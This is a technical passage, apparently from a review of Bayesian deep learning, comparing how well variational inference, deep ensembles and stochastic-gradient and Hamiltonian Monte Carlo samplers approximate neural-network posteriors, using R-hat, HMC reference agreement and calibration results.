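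Farquhar and colleagues compared published ImageNet results for two versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent visits late in training. ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For a 152-layer network, the version without correlations had higher accuracy than the version with some correlations (80.0% against 79.1%), a slightly worse log-likelihood (−0.86 against −0.82) and a higher expected calibration error (0.057 against 0.028). Farquhar and colleagues call the differences marginal, which is fair for accuracy and log-likelihood, but the calibration error was about twice as large without correlations. A second network, with 161 layers, showed a similar pattern, with identical accuracy and calibration errors of 0.046 without correlations and 0.020 with some.

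## Do samplers reach the posterior's many modes?

A mean-field fit with one Gaussian per weight covers a single mode. A sampler that ran forever would visit every mode in proportion to its probability, but in a finite run a chain may never cross the improbable region between two modes. Whether this harms the sampler's predictions depends on which functions the networks in the missed modes compute.

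### Copies and different functions

A layer of 50 tanh units can be reordered in $50!$, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, ways without changing the function the network computes. Because tanh is odd, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also changes nothing, which gives another factor of $2^{50}$. Every setting of the weights therefore has about $3 \times 10^{79}$ equivalent arrangements. These all have the same likelihood and, under the usual zero-centred Gaussian prior, the same prior probability, so the posterior repeats each mode that many times. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues note in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that even small Bayesian networks easily exceed $10^{200}$ such modes.

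No sampler could visit them all, but none needs to. Suppose the posterior consists of $K$ copies $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each with a share $1/K$ of the probability. Then

$$p(y|x,D) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int p(y|x,w)\,p_k(w)\,dw = \int p(y|x,w)\,p_1(w)\,dw$$

because all $K$ integrals are equal. A chain that explores one copy thoroughly gives exactly the right predictions.

Leaving out a mode changes the average if that mode computes a different function from the others. Fisher and Marzouk built their 1,000 equally good candidate networks without reordering or rescaling any units, so the networks' predictions really do differ. How many candidates matter to the average depends on the sizes of the network and the training set. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of their 200,000 random candidates had a posterior probability above one in a million. With more inputs, and about as many training examples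 as hidden units, often only one did.

### What long HMC chains showed

The usual check on a sampler is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The statistic R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Take $m$ chains of $n$ samples each, and follow one number, such as the probability that each sampled network gives to "cat" for one test image. Let $V_w$ be the average variance within a chain and $V_b$ the variance of the chains' averages. The version that Izmailov and colleagues use is

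$$\hat{R} = \frac{m+1}{m}\left(\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{V_b}{V_w}\right) - \frac{n-1}{mn}$$

R-hat is about 1 if the chains have the same average, and it rises if each chain is stuck in its own region, because $V_b$ is then large relative to $V_w$. The table gives examples for three chains of 240 samples, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Averages of the three chains | R-hat |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
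| 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 1.33 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 6.33 |

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for three HMC chains on CIFAR-10 and three on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, so for most predictions one chain varied nearly as much as all three together. The chains mixed less well over the weights. Most weights had a low R-hat, but enough had very large values to show that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

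Other checks agree. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. On a small regression problem with three clusters of points, two separate chains gave almost identical predictive bands.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior must contain connected regions in which networks compute different functions. They infer this because a single HMC chain produced varied predictions, although such a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes. This fits earlier work on mode connectivity. In 2018, two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler, found that separately trained networks, which look like isolated optima, are usually connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Izmailov and colleagues add that a sampler can travel along some of these paths.

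They also plotted the posterior on a flat plane through the 1st, 51st and 101st samples of one chain, and the samples fell on three peaks that looked separate. The peaks may still be connected outside that plane, just as a ring is connected even though a plane cutting through it can meet it in two separate patches.

The evidence has limits. R-hat only compares chains with each other, so it would be 1 even if all three settled in the same one of two modes and missed half the posterior. The chains also did not fully agree. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities had an R-hat above 1.1, and on about 6% of the test images one chain favoured a different class from the other two combined. Finally, the image network used a smooth activation function, chosen because it made HMC accept more proposals.

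Sommer and colleagues found less connected posteriors in smaller networks. They fitted fully connected networks with at most 64 units per layer to regression data, using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that sets its trajectory length automatically. In a seven-layer network, different chains settled on clearly separate values for the first-layer weights. In deeper layers the chains spread out and overlapped, and in the output layer they narrowed again. Sommer and colleagues conjecture that the inputs constrain what each first-layer unit does, while units in the middle layers can swap roles.

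If so, the number of chains needed does not grow with the number of copies, because only the few distinct modes of the early layers need separate chains. Their results support this. Test log-likelihood improved with more chains and more samples per chain, and 12 chains were enough for good results. Earlier work that ran more than 1,200 chains also found that the gains levelled off early.

These findings change what R-hat can show about a neural network:

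- Two chains in different copies of one mode have different weights, so their R-hat is high even if their predictions are identical.
- Chains move more in the deeper layers, which increases $V_w$ and lowers R-hat there. An average over all the weights can then suggest convergence although the chains never met in the first layer.
- In Sommer and colleagues' well-calibrated models, the chains' predictions differed substantially because the chains had found different modes. Demanding an R-hat near 1 for predictions would penalise this.

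One proposed check splits each chain into four parts and computes R-hat between them. This tests whether a chain has settled down, but it cannot show whether the chain has missed other modes.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether one chain is enough, perhaps partly because their networks differ in size. Izmailov and colleagues' regression network had 100 units in each of three hidden layers, and their image network was much larger. Many of Sommer and colleagues' networks had 16 units per layer. Extra units give a chain more ways to change the weights without worsening the fit, so wider networks may have better-connected posteriors, but neither study tested this by varying width alone.

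### Do cyclical step sizes find new modes?

HMC takes too much computation for routine use, so it matters in practice whether cyclical step sizes help minibatch samplers reach new modes. Zhang and colleagues first tested their schedule on a two-dimensional mixture of 25 Gaussians, with four chains of 50,000 steps each. Ordinary SGLD found four of the 25 modes, and the cyclical version found all of them.

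They then trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and collected three samples from each of four cycles. The 12 samples formed four clusters in weight space, while 12 samples from the ordinary sampler formed one. As a further test, they moved in a straight line between the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of two samples and measured the test error of the network with weights

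$$\lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)\,w_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The error rose sharply in the middle when the samples came from neighbouring cycles, and changed smoothly when both came from the ordinary sampler.

Kim and colleagues applied the same test to a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and got a different result. The error between the cyclical sampler's samples stayed fairly low, and on a plane through three of them, they seemed to lie in a single mode, while the members of a deep ensemble clearly lay in separate modes. Kim and colleagues' own sampler, which uses two small neural networks trained on other image tasks to help steer the momentum, had a barrier between every pair of samples.

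The straight-line test is more informative when it finds no barrier. A barrier does not show that two networks compute different functions, because even copies of one network can have a barrier between them, as in the earlier example of $|x|$. It also does not show that the modes are disconnected, since a curved path may go around the barrier. But if there is no barrier, the two networks share a region, so Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that their cyclical runs stayed in one region.

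Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that their samples computed different functions. Individual samples from the cyclical run had a higher test error than those from the ordinary run, but their average had a lower one, so the networks must have made different mistakes. Whether a schedule finds new modes may also depend on the setting, which could explain the disagreement between the studies. Zhang and colleagues used a larger network and a temperature below 1, and the two teams tuned their step sizes separately.

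Separate chains help even where the schedule works. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for SGLD, where a pass is one run through the training data.

| Step sizes | Chains | Total passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 1 | 200 | 23.23% |
| Decreasing | 4 | 400 | 21.16% |
| Decreasing | 4 | 800 | 20.29% |
| Cyclical | 1 | 200 | 20.55% |
| Cyclical | 4 | 800 | 19.37% |

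One cyclical chain did better than four short ordinary chains that together used twice the computation. Running four cyclical chains lowered the error by more than another percentage point, so a single chain had either missed some of the useful variety or collected too few samples.

Each cycle begins with plain optimisation, so jumping to a new mode amounts to restarting training, and the number of visits to a mode need not be proportional to its posterior probability.

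### Many chains from trained networks

If a single chain can't reliably move between modes, researchers can instead start many chains in different places, but random starting points often fail. In Sommer and colleagues' experiments, HMC with fixed settings beat linear regression in only 1% of cases. NUTS did much better with tanh units, but many of its chains still failed in larger networks and with ReLU units. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and has a zero gradient, so a chain that starts with many such units may get stuck almost immediately.

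One remedy is to train several networks in the usual way from different random starts, then begin one chain at each trained network. This cuts the warm-up from 10,000 steps to 100. The final prediction averages over the samples from all the chains. The method is known as a Bayesian deep ensemble, and a plain deep ensemble is the special case in which each chain contributes only its starting point.

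This design can separate the benefit of several starting points from the benefit of sampling around each one. The table gives the test log-likelihood of ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 units.

| Data set | One network | Deep ensemble | Warm-started chains, 10 samples | Warm-started chains, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
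| Concrete | −0.99 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 1.74 | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.08 |

On the protein data, the ensemble was hardly better than one network, and nearly all the improvement came from sampling around each solution. On the concrete data, most of the improvement came from having several networks. On the energy data, the gain from sampling was smaller than the variation between runs. The chains could be unstable. On the concrete data, their RMSE averaged 0.70 with 100 samples, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble, but fell to 0.31 with 1,000 samples.

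Sommer and Rügamer report a similar pattern on the airfoil data with a three-layer network, where an ensemble needed 35 members to match a single warm-started chain of 1,000 samples. Exploring around one mode can therefore help as much as finding many more modes. They argue that chains should run in parallel because successive samples from a single chain become more correlated as the number of weights grows. In support, they cite a 2025 follow-up to the original method that replaces NUTS with constant-energy sampling.

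Parallel chains can give modes the wrong weights. Suppose one mode holds 80% of the posterior probability and another holds 20%, but the optimiser that sets the starting points is equally likely to end up in either. If five of ten chains start in each mode and none cross, the pooled samples give each mode half the weight. Running these chains longer would not correct this, though a single long chain that could cross between the modes would. Sommer and Rügamer see better weighting of samples as a way to improve predictions further.

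### Do deep ensembles approximate the posterior?

The chains start from a deep ensemble, which already represents part of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging several good but different networks approximates the Bayesian model average. Izmailov and colleagues later found that an ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field inference, which supports this view. They also note that an ensemble represents only the modes and not the regions around them.

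Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put the methods in a common framework. Each method looks for a distribution $Q$ over the weights that makes the following quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)] + \lambda\,D(Q, P)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution such as the prior, $D$ measures the distance between $Q$ and $P$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that distance. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda$ is 1, the objective is the negative ELBO, and the exact posterior minimizes it when $Q$ is unrestricted.

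An ensemble trains each member on its own loss, with nothing to keep the members apart. The KL divergence from $Q$ to the prior has one term that penalises improbable weights and another that rewards spread. Weight decay supplies only the first. In Langevin sampling, the injected noise supplies the spread, so a deep ensemble behaves like a set of Langevin chains without the noise.

In linear regression with weight decay, for example, the loss has a single minimum, so every member converges to it and the ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty, although the exact posterior is a Gaussian with nonzero width. When several minima are equally good, every way of dividing the members among them gives the same average loss, so the division depends on the random starts. Wild and colleagues propose adding a term that pushes the members apart, and prove that the resulting algorithms converge to a unique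 best distribution.

Sommer and Rügamer therefore treat ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Others defend the Bayesian interpretation by changing the assumptions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) specifies conditions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method, and processes the trained networks to obtain a variational approximation. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets ensembles as Bayesian inference with a prior learned from the data. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an ensemble can make predictions similar to the posterior's without matching the posterior's shape.

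Variational inference also benefits from several starting points, and *A benchmark study on reliable molecular supervised learning via Bayesian learning* (2020) credits Wilson and Izmailov with proposing to combine several fits. Comparisons do not always account for this. In Izmailov and colleagues' classification tests, one of the SGLD results pooled five chains and the deep ensemble had 50 members, but the variational result came from a single fit that started at one trained network. Part of any gap between these results may therefore be due to the number of starting points.

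Using several starts can make a method much less likely to miss a mode. Suppose the posterior has two equally likely modes, and each start is equally likely to lead to either. A single variational fit always misses one of them, as does a single chain that cannot cross between them. With five independent starts, the probability of missing one is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, and with ten it is 0.2%. These probabilities are the same for variational fits and stuck chains.

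## Which method's predictions come closer to the true posterior's?

To measure how much missed modes and correlations affect an image classifier's predictions, researchers usually compare those predictions with ones made from the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues released.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues used ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. They removed its batch normalisation because it makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in the batch, and Bayes' rule requires the likelihood to be a product over images. They also left out data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. They trained every method on the same 40,960 images at a temperature of 1.

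For the reference, they ran three HMC chains with a prior variance of 1/5 for each weight. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks in total. The cheaper methods worked as follows:

- Mean-field inference started with its means at the weights of a trained network and with a variance of 0.01 for each weight. Its predictions average 50 networks drawn from the fitted distribution.
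- The deep ensemble averages 50 separately trained networks.
- SGLD and SGHMC used a constant step size and kept 900 samples per chain.
- Two cyclical versions of SGHMC, one of them with a preconditioner, kept 180 samples per chain.

They ran three chains of each minibatch sampler. The scores are averages over three independent runs, so each sampler's score probably describes a single chain. The table's last column shows how far each method moves from the total variation of one trained network (0.190) towards that of an HMC chain (0.074).

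| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 47% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 65% |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 | 68% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | 69% |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 | 70% |
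| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 | 78% |
| One HMC chain | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 100% |

The bottom row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined, which sets a practical ceiling on agreement with the reference. Their predicted classes differ on 6% of the test images. Cyclical SGHMC predicts a different class from the reference on 7.3% of the images, and mean-field inference does so on 11.3%, nearly twice the rate between HMC chains.

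Agreement looks high for every method partly because most predictions are correct. The reference is right on about 90% of the images and mean-field inference on 86%, so they must agree on at least about 76% however different their posteriors are. Total variation is the stricter measure, and mean-field inference closes less than half of the gap on it.

The gap between mean-field inference and the samplers is far larger than the variation between runs, which is 0.24 percentage points of agreement for mean-field inference. The ranking of the samplers is less certain. Cyclical SGHMC's agreement is 0.7 points higher than ordinary SGHMC's, but it varies by 0.5 points between runs.

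The deep ensemble and SGLD are about equally close to HMC. Izmailov and colleagues write in their preprint that the ensemble beats both SGLD and SGHMC on total variation, but they report 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC, which puts the ensemble slightly farther from HMC.

Some experimental choices may have affected the ranking. Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method for accuracy on validation data, so a method tuned for closeness to HMC might do better. They trained the single network with a weight decay of 10, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, half of HMC's. If the ensemble's members used the same setting, they were approximating a slightly different posterior from HMC's.

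### Why the better-calibrated method can be further from the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues also compared the entropies of the predictions, because total variation does not show whether a method is too confident or too cautious. The single network, the deep ensemble and mean-field inference were all more confident than HMC. SGLD and preconditioned cyclical SGHMC matched HMC's spread of entropies most closely, though SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC and preconditioned cyclical SGHMC slightly more.

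Mean-field inference's overconfidence fits the theory, since a factorised Gaussian that covers one mode is usually too narrow. The HMC samples suggest that the posterior is wide, because most weights vary about as much in them as under the prior. The prior's variance is 0.2, twenty times the mean-field fit's initial variance.

Mean-field inference and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated methods on CIFAR-10 because HMC itself is underconfident there. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 90.3% for the HMC samples and an expected calibration error of 0.069, almost all from underconfidence, so their average confidence must be about 83.5%. A method that copied HMC perfectly would have the same calibration error, while one about seven points more confident with the same accuracy could have an error near zero.

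An exact posterior can be badly calibrated because Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only on average over data sets drawn from the model's own prior and likelihood. CIFAR-10 was not generated by a network with random Gaussian weights. Good calibration on it is useful for anyone relying on the predictions, but it is weak evidence that mean-field inference has found the posterior.

### CIFAR-100 and IMDB

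Izmailov and colleagues reported agreement and total variation only for CIFAR-10 and a version with corrupted images. For CIFAR-100 and IMDB, they reported ordinary test scores. The HMC reference had 120 samples for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for IMDB, where the network combined convolutional and recurrent layers. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all three data sets. Calibration was similar across most methods, though mean-field inference did especially well on CIFAR-100 and the single trained network did worst on both image data sets.

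These results show that averaging over a well-sampled posterior can predict better than methods that need less computation. They don't show which of those methods is closest to the posterior, because a method can improve its test scores while moving further from the posterior. The IMDB comparison also mixes the effect of the inference method with the effect of the prior. HMC used a prior variance of 1/40, while SGLD and mean-field inference used 1/5, so the methods were not approximating the same posterior.

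### Is HMC a fair reference?

Gillis and Trappenberg still call the HMC runs a gold-standard reference in their 2026 survey. Apart from the mixing statistics in the previous section, the main evidence for the runs is how their predictions changed as Izmailov and colleagues discarded more of the early samples. On IMDB the scores showed no trend, so the chains had apparently settled within ten iterations. On CIFAR-10 the scores rose slowly and levelled off after about 50, which is why Izmailov and colleagues left out the first 50 samples.

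The weak point is the 94% agreement between chains, which Seligmann and colleagues report critics consider too low for the samples to represent the true posterior faithfully. Chance probably does not explain all of the difference between chains. Suppose the sampled networks split evenly between two classes on an image. If all the samples were independent, the average of one chain's 240 networks would typically differ from the average of the other 480 by about 0.03. Most images are less evenly split, yet the mean distance is 0.074. The samples within a chain must therefore be fairly similar, or the chains must be sampling different regions, or both.

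How much could an imperfect reference change the ranking? Total variation obeys the triangle inequality. Let $H$ be the HMC reference, $T$ the true posterior, and $A$ and $B$ two cheaper methods. Then

$$d(B,T) - d(A,T) \;\ge\; d(B,H) - d(A,H) - 2\,d(H,T)$$

The predictions of mean-field inference are 0.136 from the reference and those of cyclical SGHMC are 0.099 from it, a difference of 0.037. The order is certain only if the reference is within half that difference, 0.0185, of the true posterior's predictions. If the three chains have independent errors of similar size, the distance of 0.074 between one chain and the other two implies that the pooled reference is off by about 0.035, which exceeds this limit. Errors shared by all the chains would add to the 0.035.

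So the ranking is likely but not proved. Random errors in the reference would increase every method's measured distance from it by a similar amount, leaving the order unchanged. The order would reverse only if the errors favoured the samplers on many images, which could happen if HMC and the minibatch samplers miss the same regions of the posterior. The deep ensemble and SGLD are only 0.005 apart, so the reference is not accurate enough to rank them.

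The HMC reference also describes only one posterior, for one network, one prior and unaugmented images. A method trained on augmented images approximates a different distribution, so its distance from HMC includes the difference between the two distributions.

### Several variational fits instead of one

The mean-field result in the first table comes from a single fit. To test how much the number of fits matters, Seligmann and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with many approximate methods and scored each against the same HMC samples, both as a single fit and as an ensemble. Their mean-field method was Bayes by Backprop with the KL term multiplied by 0.2. They also tested SWAG and an earlier version of IVON.

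| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 92.5% | 0.045 | 90.6% | 0.172 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.010 | 92.3% | 0.144 |
| Bayes by Backprop, one fit | 89.8% | 0.046 | 90.0% | 0.161 |
| Bayes by Backprop, several fits | 92.9% | 0.018 | 93.0% | 0.122 |
| IVON, one fit | 84.2% | 0.025 | 87.4% | 0.145 |
| IVON, several fits | 88.1% | 0.077 | 92.1% | 0.107 |
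| SWAG, one fit | 92.1% | 0.042 | 91.0% | 0.130 |
| SWAG, several fits | 94.0% | 0.099 | 92.7% | 0.107 |

A single Bayes by Backprop fit was further from HMC than the deep ensemble was, as in the earlier experiment, but several fits combined were closer than the ensemble on both measures. Much of the gap between mean-field inference and ensembles therefore comes from using only one starting point. Some of the rest comes from the factorised Gaussian describing a single mode poorly, since one SWAG fit, which records some correlations between weights, had a lower total variation from HMC than the whole deep ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that describing each mode well matters most.

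The pooled IVON and SWAG fits had the lowest total variation of all the entries, but also the highest calibration errors. Both were underconfident, as HMC is. The pooled IVON fits were also less accurate than one ordinary network, so predictions closer to the posterior's were not necessarily better calibrated or more accurate.

This table is not directly comparable with the first. A single trained network reached 92.5% accuracy here and 83.4% there, which suggests that Seligmann and colleagues trained on augmented images. That would explain why their deep ensemble was further from HMC (0.144 against 0.115). Their results show that pooling helps variational inference, but they did not test any minibatch samplers, so it is unclear whether pooled variational inference matches sampling.

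### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference directly compared variational and sampling methods. Entrants had to match the predictions of HMC samples, and a good test score alone earned no credit. The competition's website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), lists a light track, which used CIFAR-10, and an extended track, which added medical images and small regression problems with a gap in the training inputs. All entrants had to use the same network for each task. The competition drew hundreds of submissions, according to the organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022).

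A variational entry by Thomas Möllenhoff and four colleagues won both tracks, according to *Neurips* (2021), a post on the website of the winners, Team ApproxBayes. RIKEN-AIP (2021), the Japanese institute where most of the team worked, traces the method to two papers on the Bayesian learning rule. One of them supplied the update that keeps variances positive, an update that IVON later adopted. Shen and colleagues list the winner as a mixture of several IVON fits, ahead of an entry that combined SWAG with SGLD.

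The result shows that variational inference can come very close to HMC, which is unexpected given the first table. But the winning entry, unlike the mean-field fit in that table, used natural gradients and covered several modes. Every winning entry covered several modes, and the organisers concluded that this matters a great deal. They also argued that deep ensembles should not be considered a non-Bayesian alternative to single-mode methods.

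The ranking may not generalise far. Seligmann and colleagues point out that competition entries are usually heavily tuned and modified for their tasks, so they are a poor guide to how well the underlying methods work elsewhere.

The entry that came second in the light track and third in the extended one was neither a standard variational method nor a sampler of the posterior. Delaunoy and Louppe (2022), in *SAE*, built on anchored ensembles, in which each network has its own random "anchor" drawn from the prior. Weight decay pulls the network towards its anchor instead of towards zero:

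$$\text{loss}(w) = -\log p(D|w) + \frac{\lVert w - w_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

Different anchors lead to different solutions, which under Gaussian assumptions are distributed roughly like the posterior. When the data contain no information about a weight, its solution is its anchor, so the solutions have exactly the prior's variance. The solutions vary too little when the data are informative. For example, if a weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data contribute three times as much information as the prior, the posterior variance is 1/4, but the solutions have a variance of only 1/16.

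Training every network from scratch limits the size of the ensemble. In the sequential version, the anchor moves in small random steps through the prior, and each network starts from the previous network's weights, so two passes through the data are enough to adjust it. With the same total training, Delaunoy and Louppe obtained 4,510 networks instead of 100. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, agreement with HMC rose from 86.2% to 90.3%, and total variation fell from 0.199 to 0.133. On IMDB, the 100 separate networks were closer to HMC, with 92.6% agreement and a total variation of 0.086, compared with 91.6% and 0.099 for the sequential ones. Delaunoy and Louppe suspect that some posteriors are easier than others to explore in small steps.

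The 100 separately trained networks had a higher total variation on CIFAR-10 than the single network in the first table (0.199 against 0.190). Each was trained for only 100 passes through the data, while the single network was trained for 500. Training differences can evidently affect scores as much as the choice between families of methods, so scores from separate studies give only a rough ranking, even when they use the same reference.

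### Starting a minibatch sampler where HMC started

A minibatch sampler may differ from HMC because it starts in a worse place or because it explores too little from there. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, separated these two causes by starting SGHMC from the HMC chain's position at the end of its warm-up. They drew ten samples and measured how much the sampled networks' predictions differed from each other.

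| Sampler | Diversity of predictions | Average loss of one network | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.347 | 0.800 | 0.381 |
| SGHMC | 0.162 | 0.690 | 0.464 |
| SGHMC with expanded weights | 0.339 | 0.739 | 0.353 |

The loss is the negative log-likelihood on test images, so lower is better. SGHMC's networks individually had lower loss than HMC's, but they were less than half as diverse, and their average had a higher loss. Relative to the size of the weights, successive SGHMC samples were about a fifth as far apart as successive HMC samples. A good starting point is not enough, because SGHMC moves too little between samples.

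The remedy is to write each weight matrix as a product of three matrices, $W = PVQ$, and update all three. The network can still compute the same functions, and one can multiply the matrices back together before making predictions. The gradient's effect on $W$ depends on the current $P$, $V$ and $Q$, which enlarges the steps in some directions without making training unstable. With this change, the predictions were nearly as diverse as HMC's.

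Two samplers can be equally diverse without sampling the same distribution. The expanded sampler's weights were about four times as far apart as HMC's in absolute terms, and its averaged prediction had a lower loss than HMC's, whereas an exact copy of the HMC posterior would match on both. The comparison also used only ten samples per method. A longer SGHMC chain, such as the 900-sample chains in the first table, can make up for some of SGHMC's short moves.

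## Why do some comparisons come out against sampling?

Variational inference sometimes does better than sampling in studies that score predictions on test data instead of measuring how far they are from HMC's predictions. One study found that samplers did worse than ordinary training. Such results can come from a sampler that explored too little, but also from a poor prior, a misleading score or a difference in temperature.

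### Better coverage from mean-field inference than from HMC

Sheinkman and Wade drew 500 training points and 100 test points from the curve $y = x^2\sin(10x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 2 and Gaussian noise added. They fitted fully connected networks with ReLU or sigmoid units, using either mean-field inference or the NUTS version of HMC. One series of networks had a single hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units, and another had one to six hidden layers of 20 units each. They also trained on 370 points from the middle of the input range and tested on 130 points from its two ends. They did not test any minibatch samplers, so the results are not direct evidence about SGLD or SGHMC.

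| Test | Accuracy (RMSE) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any width | HMC better | Mean-field better |
| More layers | Mean-field with ReLU improves with depth, HMC does not | Mean-field with ReLU improves with depth |
| Inputs outside the training range | HMC with ReLU better in narrow networks, mean-field with ReLU in the widest | HMC close to zero |

Mean-field inference failed badly with 1,000 or more sigmoid units in one layer, where its predictions reverted to the prior, as Coker and colleagues' theorem predicts. Its better coverage also doesn't show that it recognised unfamiliar inputs, because with 200 ReLU units neither method's interval widened outside the training range as it should have.

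### Was poor mixing the cause?

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC's intervals were too narrow because the chain mixed poorly and explored only part of the posterior. Their chains had 1,000 warm-up steps and between 1,000 and 4,000 samples. Sommer and Rügamer would recommend starting chains from trained networks and running them in parallel. On the airfoil data, with three hidden layers of 16 units, even one such chain had a higher test log-likelihood than a mean-field fit. But that experiment used different data and did not measure coverage, so it does not show that starting from trained networks would fix the intervals in Sheinkman and Wade's problem.

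One of their own checks counts against the simplest version of the mixing explanation. They ran HMC on the 20-unit ReLU network from ten random starting points, and combining the runs barely changed the RMSE or the coverage. If each chain had been stuck in a mode with a different function, combining them should have widened the intervals. The same procedure did improve mean-field inference, especially its coverage.

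The prior on the noise is another possible cause. The network learns the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, and Sheinkman and Wade gave it a half-normal prior of scale 0.001, although the noise in the data has scale 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, which fits the way they describe their weight priors, then for a network that fits the true curve the log posterior of $\sigma$ is, up to a constant,

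$$-500\log\sigma \;-\; \frac{500 \times 0.25^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2 \times 0.001^2}$$

This prior peaks at about 0.07. The model then treats the data as about 3.4 times more precise than they are. This makes its interval for the curve too narrow by roughly the same factor and encourages it to fit the noise. A perfect sampler would reproduce this overconfidence. Mean-field inference used the same prior, but its tendency to overstate uncertainty near the data may have offset the error. If the two numbers are variances instead, the prior peaks at 0.43 against a true value of 0.5 and does little harm.

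HMC does better in small networks when the noise level is right. In Izmailov and colleagues' regression on three clusters of points, the model had the correct noise level and the same weight prior that generated the data. Predictions from both HMC chains became less certain away from the clusters, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of the mean. On five small real data sets, a single HMC chain also matched or beat the alternatives, including a variational method, on nearly every score. These runs used far longer trajectories than most HMC studies, so they do not separate the effects of the prior and the sampler's settings, but they suggest that narrow intervals are not typical of HMC in small networks.

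### When the score punishes the better approximation

Yao and colleagues compared ten methods against a long HMC run. Six fitted an approximate distribution: Bayes by Backprop, three with more flexible distributions, and two that replace the usual KL divergence, one of them probabilistic backpropagation. The others were dropout, deep ensembles, SGLD and SGHMC. They ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

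As described earlier, probabilistic backpropagation scored better than HMC on the cubic curve, and this was not an isolated case. The table adds other methods and a second regression problem, where the network's flexibility suited the data. The training set for the second problem had 80 points in two clusters, plus two points between the clusters. "Width" is the average width of the 95% interval.

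| Method | Cubic curve: log-likelihood | Cubic curve: width | Second curve: log-likelihood | Second curve: coverage | Second curve: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
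| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

On the cubic curve, the noise alone gives an interval of width 1.96. The intervals from probabilistic backpropagation and SGLD were close to that width, so they included almost no uncertainty about the weights. Yet these methods had two of the three best scores. SGHMC had the worst score of the ten methods, although Yao and colleagues judged its predictions the most similar to HMC's. Coverage was 100% for every method, so it could not distinguish them.

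On the second curve the ranking nearly reversed, and SGHMC had the best score. Test log-likelihood on the cubic curve alone would have made SGHMC look like the worst method. SGLD was too certain and SGHMC too uncertain, so a result for one minibatch sampler may not hold for another.

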